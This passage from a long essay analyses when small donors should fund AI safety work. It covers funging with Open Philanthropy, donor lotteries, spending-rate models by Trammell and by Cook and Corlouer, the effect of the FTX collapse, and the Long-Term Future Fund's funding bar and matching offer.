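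In December 2016, Shulman combined the lottery with funging to argue that small donors could do at least as well as the largest ones. To funge, a donor who thinks Open Philanthropy chooses better than they do can give to a grantee it already plans to support, then ask Open Philanthropy to reduce its grant by the same amount. Good Ventures keeps that money to spend later, so each dollar of the gift is worth as much as Good Ventures' last dollar. Donors who choose something else are implicitly claiming that they can do better.

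Shulman thought they often could, especially with budgets between $100,000 and $100 million, which a small donor could reach through a donor lottery. Open Philanthropy was granting well over $1,000 for every hour its staff worked, so a smaller funder could study each grant more closely. A smaller funder can also make controversial grants without putting billions of dollars of other work at risk. Karnofsky had described how supporting Fed Up, a campaign on US monetary policy, led people to speculate about Open Philanthropy's motives and took up staff time.

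His best evidence came from AI safety. Since 2012 Nick Beckstead and an anonymous donor had run a small fund that supported young organisations working on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Open Philanthropy started funding the same areas years later, and Beckstead then had more trouble finding opportunities as promising and neglected as the earlier ones.

In a simple model Shulman used, every doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good, so when funding grows tenfold, the value of another dollar falls by 90 percent. A small donor who expects a large funder to arrive soon therefore has a strong reason to give first, even though the large funder may choose its grants more carefully.

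One reader objected that Shulman was answering the wrong question. Matching Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar is easy, the reader argued, but many donors want to know how much good that dollar does compared with a few years earlier, before the large funder took the best projects. The same objection applies to donors choosing between giving this year and giving later. A donor who funges with the large funder is guaranteed its marginal value in either year, but still doesn't know in which year that value will be higher.

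A lottery doesn't solve this problem, and it can create another. In a small field, the best project may need only $300,000. A 10 percent chance of giving it $1 million is then worth much less than a certain $100,000, because the project has no good use for most of the million.

### Todd's two cases

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that by 2021 donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. This movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and much of AI safety's funding comes from it. The commitments gave small donors a new reason to wonder whether they mattered, and Todd had met people who doubted that their donations did anything.

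He replied in November 2021 with an example. Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does technical research on AI safety. If a small donor adds $1,000, one of two things can happen:

1. The centre has $1,000 more. The gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant.
2. Open Philanthropy gives the centre $1,000 less next time and can spend the money on something else long-termist.

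In practice it will be some mixture, but Todd thought the gift would be about as cost-effective as a marginal Open Philanthropy grant either way. Unlike Shulman, he didn't assume that the donor would ask the funder to cut its grant.

A commenter was less optimistic about both cases. An organisation that has already hired every good candidate may have little use for more money, so the next $1,000 could do far less than the last. And Open Philanthropy might take years to find a good use for the freed money. It was giving away less than 2 percent of its capital a year, presumably because the next-best grants were a lot worse. Todd answered that returns across the whole community fall gradually, even if they fall steeply at one organisation. That's plausible for global health, but less so for AI safety in 2021, when Open Philanthropy was struggling to find enough people to fund.

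Todd also thought small donors could sometimes do better than large ones by acting as *angel donors*. In business, angel investors back companies early, and venture capital funds put in larger sums once the companies have shown promise. Small donors could do the same for projects that large funders might expand later. He suggested several places to look:

- people the donor already knows and trusts, who might need money to change careers or attend graduate school
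- grants too small to be worth a large funder's time
- problems on which no grantmaker specialises
- political campaigns that can't legally take more than about $5,000 from one person

The large funder is unlikely to pay for any of these, so the offset share is close to zero. Todd encouraged people giving between $100,000 and $2 million a year to take this seriously, perhaps by spending a day or two each month researching one area. He warned that it wasn't easy, because large funders have already considered and rejected many of the organisations that say they need money.

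He saw one role for small donors who save. If Good Ventures spends its fortune within a few decades and no comparable funder replaces it, there could be much less money later, and these donors could then give what they had saved.

### How long a freed dollar waits

Todd didn't say when Open Philanthropy would spend the money freed up by a small donor's gift. A funder with a fixed annual budget spends it the same year, while one with a fixed bar for grants keeps it in the endowment.

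Suppose a funder gives away a constant share s of its endowment each year. Ignoring investment returns, it will have spent a fraction 1 − (1 − s)ᵗ of a freed dollar after t years.

| Spending rate | Spent within 5 years | Spent within 10 years | Spent within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| 3 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent | 46 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |

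An unspent dollar earns investment returns. If it grows 5 percent a year and the funder spends 5 percent a year, the funder pays out about 50 cents over ten years and still has about a dollar left. But for a donor who thinks transformative AI could arrive within ten years, money still in the endowment after that may be worth very little.

The rate in 2021 was near the bottom of the table. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing*, published that July, Todd estimated that the community was giving about $420 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of its $46 billion in committed capital. The median leader at a 2020 meeting had thought 3 percent was about right. Todd called his figures extremely rough. The $420 million was based partly on Open Philanthropy's average grants from 2017 to 2019, while the $46 billion included fortunes that had grown enormously since then. Some of the capital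 belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, who couldn't yet easily sell their stakes. Both figures covered every cause, so AI safety's own rate could have been quite different. In early 2020 Todd had thought long-termist donors were giving around 3 percent.

It isn't clear which kind of funder Open Philanthropy was in those years. According to 80,000 Hours, it reached $200–300 million a year by 2017 and then deliberately held its giving steady while it built up its staff, which sounds like a fixed budget. Sempere (2022) plotted its yearly spending against Moskovitz's wealth in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* and found little correlation, so it evidently wasn't giving away a constant share of his wealth. But Cotra's description of the long-termist side suggests a fixed bar. Quite possibly the total was fixed and the AI safety part wasn't. In that case, a dollar freed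 in AI safety might have been spent soon, but outside AI safety.

A constant spending rate is also a poor guide if the funder plans to speed up. Cotra expected spending on AI risk to be concentrated in the years before transformative AI. If Open Philanthropy timed those years correctly, it could have held a dollar freed in 2021 for several years and then spent it on better projects than any available in 2021. Economists and others have built formal models of how fast a funder should spend, but a small donor can see what is at stake with a simpler calculation.

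### When to give if a gift may be offset

For a funder with a fixed bar, the earlier formula for the good done by a gift becomes

(1 − f)m + fL

Here f is again the offset share, m is the value of another dollar to the grantee, and L is the present value of the funder's last dollar, accounting for investment growth and any loss from arriving late.

In an example with invented numbers, m is 1 and L is 0.8. The donor could instead save the money for two years. In that time it grows by 10 percent, while the best project the donor can find becomes 15 percent less valuable. Saving is then worth 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935.

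Without funging, giving now wins by 1 to 0.935. With funging, it wins only if

1 − 0.2f > 0.935

which means f must be below 0.325, or about one third. A donor who expects the large funder to cancel half the gift should wait, since giving now is worth only 0.9.

A funder with a fixed budget would spend the freed dollar this year on a project only slightly worse than the donor's choice, worth perhaps 0.97. Giving now is then worth at least 0.97 whatever the offset share, and always beats saving. Small donors therefore have much less reason to worry about funging when a funder spends fast with a fixed budget than when it spends slowly with a fixed bar.

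The one-third threshold also assumes that the later gift won't be funged. That would be reasonable for someone saving to become an angel donor, but a donor who plans to support the same sort of organisation in two years should expect the same offset then. If the funder earns the same returns as the donor, a dollar freed now and $1.10 freed in two years add the same amount to the funder's final spending, so the offset part of the gift is worth 0.8 in either case.

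| Offset share | Give now | Save, with no offset later | Save, with the same offset later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.935 | 0.80 |

If the large funder would offset a gift equally in both years, giving now is better unless the offset is complete, in which case timing makes no difference. Offsetting is therefore a reason to wait only if the donor expects less of it later. Otherwise it just makes timing matter less. The offset may build up over several years if funding gaps carry over. A donor who is unsure how large it will be would probably do better to look for a project the large funder won't support than to spend much time deciding when to give.

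### Where the argument fails

L depends on what the donor values. Money freed from an AI safety grant might go to pandemic preparedness, which Open Philanthropy also counted as long-termist, and a donor who cares about both loses little. If half the freed money leaves AI safety and the donor sees no value in where it goes, L drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and giving now beats a later gift with no offset only when the offset share is below about 0.11.

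Donors within AI safety can also differ in their values, for example over whether to fund technical research or policy work. Shulman thought that small donors who had outperformed large ones had often done so because they disagreed with them about what mattered. A donor who disagrees with a large funder in this way shouldn't ask it to offset the gift, and shouldn't expect a lottery to help unless they can find a better use for a larger sum.

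The funder may also set its bar in the wrong place. If it overestimates the value of its last dollar, it saves too much and turns down projects it should have funded. A small donor can support those projects now with little risk of displacing the funder's money. This mistake would be easy to make, because Karnofsky's benchmark moved by a factor of at least three in about a year, and Cotra's was a deliberately cautious estimate for a different field.

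A small donor can misjudge m just as easily. If an AI safety group has money for everyone it wants to hire, an extra $1,000 may sit in its bank account until the next grant. The money's value to the group could then be well below 0.8, and the gift would do more good if the large funder noticed and gave less.

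## Models of giving when others spend too slowly or too fast, 2021 to 2025

A donor who has found a project that no large funder will support must still decide which year to fund it. The simplest model of that decision takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and its results are surprisingly extreme.

### All in one year, or no difference

Let v(t) be the marginal cost-effectiveness of a gift made t years from now, and r the yearly return on investments. A dollar saved until then does

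G(t) = (1 + r)ᵗ × v(t)

units of good. A small donor's gift doesn't change v. If the donor spreads a dollar over several years, the good it does is an average of G over those years, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. So the donor does the most good by giving everything in the year when G is highest.

In this invented example, investments return 7 percent a year:

| Years from now | Good per dollar given then (v) | What a saved dollar has become | Good done (G) |
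|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | $1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | $1.07 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | $1.14 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | $1.23 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | $1.31 | 9.8 |

Waiting helps as long as v falls more slowly than the money grows, which stops being true after the second year. A donor who gave a fifth of the money each year would still do about 10.3 units of good, only 5 percent less than the best plan.

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, applied this reasoning to people who give a fixed percentage of their income each year. In a podcast interview about patient philanthropy with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), he called this schedule "almost certainly wrong". He argued that if donors as a whole are spending too slowly, someone who gives 10 percent a year should give 20 percent now and catch up on their own savings next year. If donors are spending too fast,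 that person should save the money, perhaps in a donor-advised fund so that they can't later spend it on themselves. Trammell leaned towards saving, but thought there was about a one in three chance he would change his mind within five years.

The rule applies only when the gift is small compared with what it funds. Someone who gives $30,000 to a two-person research group has probably changed how much the next dollar to that group will achieve, and may do better to spread the gift over two years.

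A large funder changes v for the whole field. If G is higher in 2027 than in 2030, the funder can do more good by moving money from 2030 to 2027. Doing so lowers v in 2027 and raises it in 2030. The funder should keep moving money until G is the same in every year it spends anything. This common G is the value of the funder's last dollar, measured in today's terms. A small donor who shares the funder's beliefs and values then gains nothing by choosing one year over another.

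Timing therefore matters to a small donor only if large funders have made a mistake, can't move their money freely, or see the future differently. Even a modest difference in beliefs is enough. Suppose a large funder plans its spending around a 4 percent chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes saved money worthless, while a small donor thinks the chance is 10 percent. By the donor's estimate, each year of waiting multiplies the value of the gift by 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94, leaving 72 percent after five years, so the donor should give everything now. If the two swapped beliefs, each year of waiting would add almost 7 percent to the gift's value, and the donor should wait until the large funder has nearly run out of money.

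### Patient and impatient funders

In the models so far, the large funder ignores the small donor. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies what happens when funders who disagree about urgency respond to each other. They all support the same cause, and each has a fixed budget to spend over an unlimited time. They care about the total spent each year, with diminishing returns, and differ only in their discount rates. A funder with a 5 percent discount rate values good done next year 5 percent less than good done now, either from impatience or because the money might be lost or useless by then.

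If a funder is acting alone and doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of good, its best spending rate equals its discount rate. A funder that discounts by 1 percent a year should then give away 1 percent of its capital a year.

With two funders, the more patient one at first spends nothing. Take a version in which both fix their plans at the start. Each has $1 billion, investments return 5 percent, and the discount rates are 5 percent and 1 percent. On its own, the impatient funder would spend $50 million a year and the patient one $10 million in the first year. Together they behave like this:

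1. The impatient funder spends $60 million a year for about 36 years, until its money is gone.
2. The patient funder gives nothing in that time, and its $1 billion grows to $6 billion.
3. It then starts to spend 1 percent a year, which is $60 million, and increases this by 4 percent a year.

Neither funder wants to change its plan. While the impatient funder spends on its preferred schedule, the patient funder sees G rise by about 4 percent a year, so it waits. Once the patient funder takes over, the impatient funder sees G fall at the same rate, so it is glad it spent everything earlier.

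Each funder also free-rides on the other. The patient funder leaves current spending to the impatient one, which spends $10 million a year more than it would alone because it knows the patient funder will pay later. In the first year, this increase exactly cancels the patient funder's saving. Trammell had described the same effect in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He said Open Philanthropy would probably offset most things listeners might fund, including saving, so that for every dollar they saved, it would on average spend a dollar more.

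For this version of the model, the patient funder starts to spend after

T = (1/i) × ln(1 + iA/pB)

years, where i and p are the impatient and patient discount rates, and A and B are their budgets. If the patient funder has $1 million instead of $1 billion, T rises from 36 years to about 170. This is how Trammell arrived at the idea that a small, patient philanthropist might invest for centuries. The smaller the patient funder's share of the money, the more it gains by following its own discount rate instead of copying the impatient majority, and in the model this advantage has no upper limit. An unusually impatient small donor has no such advantage. The most they can do is give today, when others are already spending.

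Who can commit to a plan matters a great deal. If the impatient funder moves first, it can spend even faster and run out sooner, which leaves the cause without money and forces the patient funder to step in earlier than it wanted to. The impatient funder has little reason to save money for later years, because that would only let the patient funder wait longer. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage".

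When the funders fix their plans, either at the same time or one after the other, the outcome is wasteful in the sense that both would prefer some other schedule. In the example, total spending is lower for about the first 61 years than if each funder had ignored the other, and higher after that. If both can keep revising their plans in response to each other, many outcomes are possible, and some avoid the waste. A patient funder could also pay an impatient one to slow down, for instance by promising to match whatever the impatient funder spends on the cause in twenty years' time.

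This assumes that the impatient funder cares about total spending. Some donors mostly care about what they give themselves and won't spend more when somebody else saves, so they don't offset a patient donor's savings.

This work led to a real fund, which, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021), began with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, with a goal of raising $100 million. Trammell, who sat on its management committee, expected it to do the most good if need spiked or funding fell, which corresponds to a year in which v jumps in the notation above.

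Trammell accepted that the case for waiting is much weaker in AI safety. He thought donors should spend a lot now if transformative AI was likely within about a decade, both because of the danger and because a world made rich by AI might have little use for philanthropy. If AI was likely to take longer, he found the answer ambiguous, since it could also raise investment returns or create better uses for the money. In the model, a small donor who is more worried than the large funders about AI arriving soon is the impatient party and should give now.

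### A spending plan for AGI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast AI safety funders should spend to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They treat all the money for AI safety as one fund and look for the spending plan that makes a good outcome most likely.

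Each year the fund divides its spending between *research*, which covers technical knowledge and trained people, and *influence* over the companies and governments that shape how AGI is built. Unspent money, M, grows at rate r. With x and y as the yearly spending on research and influence, the three stocks change by

- money: rM − x − y
- research: xᵃRᵇ − 0.03R
- influence: c × yᵈIᵉ − 0.25I

R and I are the existing stocks of research and influence. The exponent a is 0.3, so doubling the year's research budget produces about 23 percent more research. The exponent d is 0.2, so doubling the influence budget produces 15 percent more influence. The terms Rᵇ and Iᵉ allow earlier work to make later work cheaper or more expensive (b is 0 in the main case, and e is 0.3). Research loses 3 percent of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses 25 percent a year, and c shrinks over time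 because more people are competing for influence.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The fund doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it weights the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives that year, then adds up the results. It also discounts by 2 percent a year for other catastrophes.

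The best spending rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe. The table gives the best average rate for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the whole plan does than spending 4 percent a year forever.

| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 (median) | AGI by 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
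| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 percent a year and concluded that it was too slow. All the rates in the table are higher. The hard cases give odd results because of the S-shaped curve. A fund that starts on the flat part with decades to go does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is close, the fund has no time to save, so it spends quickly, although even the best plan doesn't help much.

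These percentages are uncertain. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at once, in a run with few samples, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 percent. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The run still supported spending slightly faster than the 3 percent rate at the time.

Several of the model's inputs went out of date quickly, so it needs to be rerun before its table can guide current giving. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, based on fortunes totalling $32.3 billion across effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the model appeared. In this model, a smaller fund should spend more slowly because it has further to go before it reaches the steep part of the curve. Changed expectations about AGI favour faster spending. The middle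 case in 2022 was a median of 2040, but by 2026 Coefficient Giving thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, which is closer to the table's 2030 column. The 3 percent figure is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

### What the model implies for one more dollar

Since one fund controls all the money, there is no small donor in the model. The nearest thing to advice for one comes from a comparison in which Cook and Corlouer change the size of the fund:

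| Starting money | Model's score (discounted chance of success) |
|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.092 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 |
| $4.4 billion | 0.332 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 |

Increasing the fund from $4 billion to $4.4 billion adds 0.015 to the probability of a good outcome. At that rate, another $10,000 adds about 1 in 2.7 million, if the fund follows its best plan. Per dollar, this is roughly 7,500 times Cotra's cautious, pandemic-based estimate for the last long-termist dollar. The gap suggests how little anyone knew about the absolute value of a dollar.

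The growth rate is important for deciding when to give, which the comparison doesn't determine. The model assumes that money for AI safety grows at 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent. Much of that growth came from new donors and from a few fortunes that had shot up, so a small donor with an ordinary index fund doesn't earn the same rate.

Suppose the field spends 2 percent of its money a year on research, and the total grows by about 18 percent a year after spending. Yearly research spending then also grows by 18 percent, and with the model's exponent of 0.3, the value of another research dollar falls by about 11 percent a year. For somebody whose savings grow at 20 percent, waiting a year multiplies the good done by 1.20 × 0.89, or about 1.07. For a small donor who earns 7 percent, it is 1.07 × 0.89, or about 0.95, a loss of 5 percent even before counting the chance that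 AGI comes first. Research going out of date favors waiting by about 3 percent a year. So a small donor can have good reason to give now even when the same inputs favor saving for the large funder.

### Objections to the model

Trammell thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, as in his own model, and might need to spend at a different rate. Cook replied that AI safety donors have similar enough goals to be treated as one actor. That is reasonable for deciding how much donors should spend in total, but it doesn't help a small donor whose gift may change what Open Philanthropy does next.

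Trammell also found a mistake in how the model handles a "fire alarm", a short period in which funders know AGI is coming and can spend what they have left. The exponents before and after the alarm differ, so how productive spending looks in one period relative to the other depends on the unit of money. If the exponents are 0.3 and 0.05, spending $100 million looks about 3 times as productive before the alarm when measured in millions of dollars, and the same $100 million looks 100 times as productive when measured in dollars. The main results avoid this problem because they leave out the fire alarm, and the run with varying inputs avoids it because it used the same returns before and after the alarm. Cook later acknowledged that this part was "subtly problematic" but hadn't recomputed it.

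Another commenter felt that lowering the funding bar enough to spend 10 or 20 percent a year would clearly be a terrible idea, and wondered which part of the model was wrong. The model assumes there is always another project to fund, slightly worse than the one before. But funders might run out of projects that do any good, or get a reputation for wasting money, and then extra spending could do harm. This objection applies most to a funder trying to spend hundreds of millions of dollars quickly, and hardly applies to an individual who knows of one good project.

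Cook and Corlouer say their model's biggest weakness is probably that it leaves out research paid for by anyone else. If universities and AI companies will do most of the safety work anyway, the timing of donations matters much less.

A more basic disagreement is whether money will still be worth anything after AGI. Michael Dickens's simpler 2021 model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, assumes that if AGI turns out to be friendly, donors' remaining capital still does good afterwards. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent a year. Even if AGI is expected within ten years, the best rate is only 5 percent. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and recommended spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything.

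Cook thought it most likely that capital won't be useful and that "more aggressive donating makes sense". Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson have since argued that philanthropists should save much of their money for when AI is advancing fastest, though Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* calls the case for waiting "much weaker for small donors". Dickens's two versions suggest that a donor's view on this could matter more than whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2050.

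### When staff time is the limit

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that donors should expect AI safety grants to become much more or less valuable over time. He argued that if Open Philanthropy thought its marginal grant in 2025 did more good than its marginal grant in 2029, it should plan to move spending from 2029 to 2025 until the two did equal good.

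A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy seemed to be short of capacity, especially for technical AI safety grants. If so, other donors might find good grants now that would be less valuable later, once Open Philanthropy had more people. Grilo answered that the argument applies to all spending, including hiring, so Open Philanthropy should spend on its team until another dollar there does as much good as another dollar of grants. By this reasoning, anyone who expects its marginal grants to get worse implies that it has made a mistake.

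Even if a large funder hires at exactly the right pace, a dollar granted this year can do more good than one granted later, because hiring takes time. Suppose Open Philanthropy could do the most good by granting $200 million this year, but its staff can only investigate $100 million. It would move money from 2029 to the present if it had people free to judge the extra grants. It can hire more people, but they may need a year or two before they can make good grants themselves.

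In the earlier notation, a funder that can move money freely makes G(t) equal to λ, the value of its last dollar, in every year. With limited staff, the condition becomes

G(t) = λ + μ(t)

where μ(t) is the extra good the funder could do if its staff could approve one more dollar of grants in year t. It is zero when there is enough staff, and positive when there isn't. Grilo's argument works for λ but not for μ. Spending the right amount on hiring makes sure that the next hire is worth the cost. It doesn't make μ zero straight away.

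It was well known by then that staffing limited how fast Open Philanthropy could spend. Trammell said in 2020 that, as he understood it, the organisation was investing its money only because it hadn't yet built the capacity to spend faster. A commenter on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* argued similarly in 2021 that its saving depended on how many good projects it could find, not on when it expected AGI. If that is right, a small donor can infer very little about Open Philanthropy's view of the future from a low spending rate. Dickens answered that the best spending rate is still worth knowing if the capacity to spend will grow.

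When a small donor should give depends mainly on whether μ is rising or falling. If the large funder is hiring quickly and will soon catch up, μ falls and the donor should give now. If its assets are growing faster than its staff, μ may rise for a while, and waiting until next year could be better. A donor who expected Open Philanthropy to catch up within a few years had a good reason to give early, even if they agreed with it about everything else.

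The donor also has to find something the staff haven't reached. A sensible grantmaker who is short of time looks for the most good per hour of work, which favours large grants. Suppose a grant takes 40 hours to investigate whatever its size, and λ is 8. A $2 million grant worth 9 per dollar does 2 million units more good than saving the money, while a $20,000 grant worth 12 per dollar does only 80,000 more. The grantmaker should take the large one first, although the small one is better value for money. If there are enough large grants to keep everyone busy, the staff may never consider the small one.

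## A sudden fall in funding and a higher bar, 2022 and 2023

In early 2022, small projects of that kind suddenly gained a rich funder. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, launched publicly in late February. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for work on AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

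The fund had also set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial of *regranting*. It gave more than a hundred people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars for projects they knew about. Its staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered the student money to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for the student to take it instead of joining a law firm.

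Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, totaling only $2 million. Todd had told small donors in November 2021 to look for grants like these because large funders wouldn't bother with them, but a few months later a large funder was paying people to find them. A small donor who paid for a friend's career change that spring may only have replaced money a regrantor would have given.

Asya Bergal, then chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, guessed that small donors' gifts would no longer be enough to support the fund's grants, and that it would rely mainly on larger funders.

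### Two losses in one year

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned in their letter of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some grantees never received money they were counting on, and others had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors.

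Good Ventures had also become poorer. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022, while its giving rose from roughly $400 million to more than $650 million. Its spending rate, measured against year-end assets, roughly tripled, and about half of that change came from the fall in assets.

About 30 percent of Open Philanthropy's giving until then had gone to long-termist work. If 2022 was typical, Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to this work that year. The Future Fund had committed two-thirds as much in under four months, so its disappearance left a gap that Open Philanthropy couldn't easily fill.

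### The pause

In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new long-termist commitments, including those for AI safety. Karnofsky explained that its funding bar would have to rise because former FTX grantees would now be applying, there was less capital, and the field was growing. He didn't yet know how much higher the bar would be. Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear any new bar. It expected to ask many other applicants to wait about a month.

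One commenter thought the marginal returns to funding should be unusually high after the fall in funding, because the people, the ideas and the vetting already done remained and only the money had gone. The commenter also pointed out that a funder who expects its bar to fall later should lower it now, although an unexpected loss of money would still raise it somewhat.

In the earlier condition for a funder with limited staff, G(t) = λ + μ(t), a lasting loss of capital raises λ, the value of the last dollar, in every year. That makes a small donor's gift more valuable but doesn't make 2022 a better year for it than 2025. The pause temporarily raised μ because Open Philanthropy stopped judging most new applications. A donor who knew of a good project that would run out of money before January had a strong reason to give at once.

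### How Open Philanthropy chose its new bar

The pause lasted about seven weeks. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* described how it had set the new bar:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all the long-termist grants of the previous 18 months. If Open Philanthropy could have made only one of two grants, the one it would have chosen ranked higher. Karnofsky merged the lists and added some grants that FTX's funders had made.
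2. The staff sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million might do much more good than the next.
3. They worked out how much they could spend each year if the long-termist capital was to last another 20 to 50 years.
4. They divided the ranking into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with that yearly amount.

They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant didn't take long to investigate.

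The yearly amount in step 3 follows from a standard formula. If investments return r a year after inflation, capital lasts T years when the funder spends this share of its starting value each year:

r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ)

At a 5 percent return, a funder that wants to exhaust its assets in 20 years can spend about 8 percent of their starting value each year, or 5.5 percent if it spreads the spending over 50 years. Open Philanthropy could roughly double its long-termist spending before reaching the 20-year pace, so its long-termist spending rate is near 4 percent.

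By value, about 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's long-termist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70 percent tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent would have passed under the new rules. He stressed that the rest weren't bad grants. He also expected total long-termist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

Karnofsky agreed with Cotra that in theory the last dollar should set the bar. He had seen several attempts to quantify this, but didn't trust any of them enough to act on it. The 2023 bar came instead from a budget, with what he called a "heavy dose of intuition".

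A small donor who expected transformative AI within ten years had good reason to think this bar was too high. Money that Open Philanthropy planned to spend over 20 to 50 years might come too late, and every rate in Cook and Corlouer's table was above 4 percent. Projects just below the bar were worth funding for that donor, and Open Philanthropy was unlikely to offset the gift.

But small donors couldn't see which projects those were. The tiers referred to particular grants, and Karnofsky gave little public detail about them. One commenter asked for the whole list so that other funders could fill gaps. Others objected that people would read a tier as a verdict on an organisation, and that the ranking was too rough for that. Staff at several organisations, including Lightcone and Rethink Priorities, said they were happy for their tiers to be public.

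Open Philanthropy offered to share some information about former FTX grantees with donors giving at least $100,000. These donors could contribute to its own effort to support the grantees, which it described as "effectively funging us", or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications. A donor with $5,000 had to find projects through friends or give to a fund.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund could afford

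The Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious choice for such a donor. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it made 263 grants, averaging $34,600. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average was above a threshold. They raised the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 because there was less money in the field, and to 2.9 in July 2023 because the fund's own money was running out. The first increase would have excluded 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

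Meanwhile, applications had risen from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 left on 3 July. It put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants above its bar.

In August, the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of what it could support at different budgets. Its staff ranked six months of applications by score and added up the costs from the top. They then invented examples based on real applications:

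| Raised over six months | Score needed | Example of a grant this would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | Four months' work by a senior contractor at a leading AI safety group ($40,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year of research on interpreting AI models, by someone with a machine learning PhD ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months of work on safety evaluations by a recent master's graduate and a senior researcher ($75,000) |
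| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a researcher to change fields after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | Travel to present a paper that the managers don't think particularly impactful ($2,000) |

This was close to a pure fixed-budget funder, with donors determining the budget. The list also gave donors a fairly concrete idea of what another dollar would buy, which Open Philanthropy hadn't given them. They couldn't use it to work out how much more good a grant scoring 2.9 did than one scoring 2.0, because the managers were mostly judging whether an application would clear the threshold and didn't score clear successes and clear failures very precisely.

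The fund's policy was to even out its spending over months but generally not over years, so unexpectedly large donations would lower its bar for grants instead of going into savings. Its managers didn't consider themselves experts on when to spend, couldn't invest aggressively, and knew that donors disliked slow funds. Donors who wanted to save money for a bad year therefore had to hold it themselves.

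### A match with a cap and a deadline

Open Philanthropy had provided about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Both organisations now wanted the fund to be more independent, so Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months, until the end of January 2024, it would give $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million. Receiving the full amount required $1.75 million from other donors. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects, received the same offer. Donations from very large funders didn't qualify for the match.

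The Long-Term Future Fund wanted $6.2 million for the six months, including $200,000 for running costs. It expected about $700,000 from individuals, which Open Philanthropy's match would turn into $2.1 million. That left a gap of $4.1 million. Another $2 million in donations would close it, though Open Philanthropy would match only the first $1.05 million of that.

A match reverses funging. Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from an individual could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less, an offset share of 1. Now the same dollar led it to give $2 more, which is an offset share of −2. The earlier formula for the good done by a gift, (1 − f)g + fh, becomes

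3g − 2h

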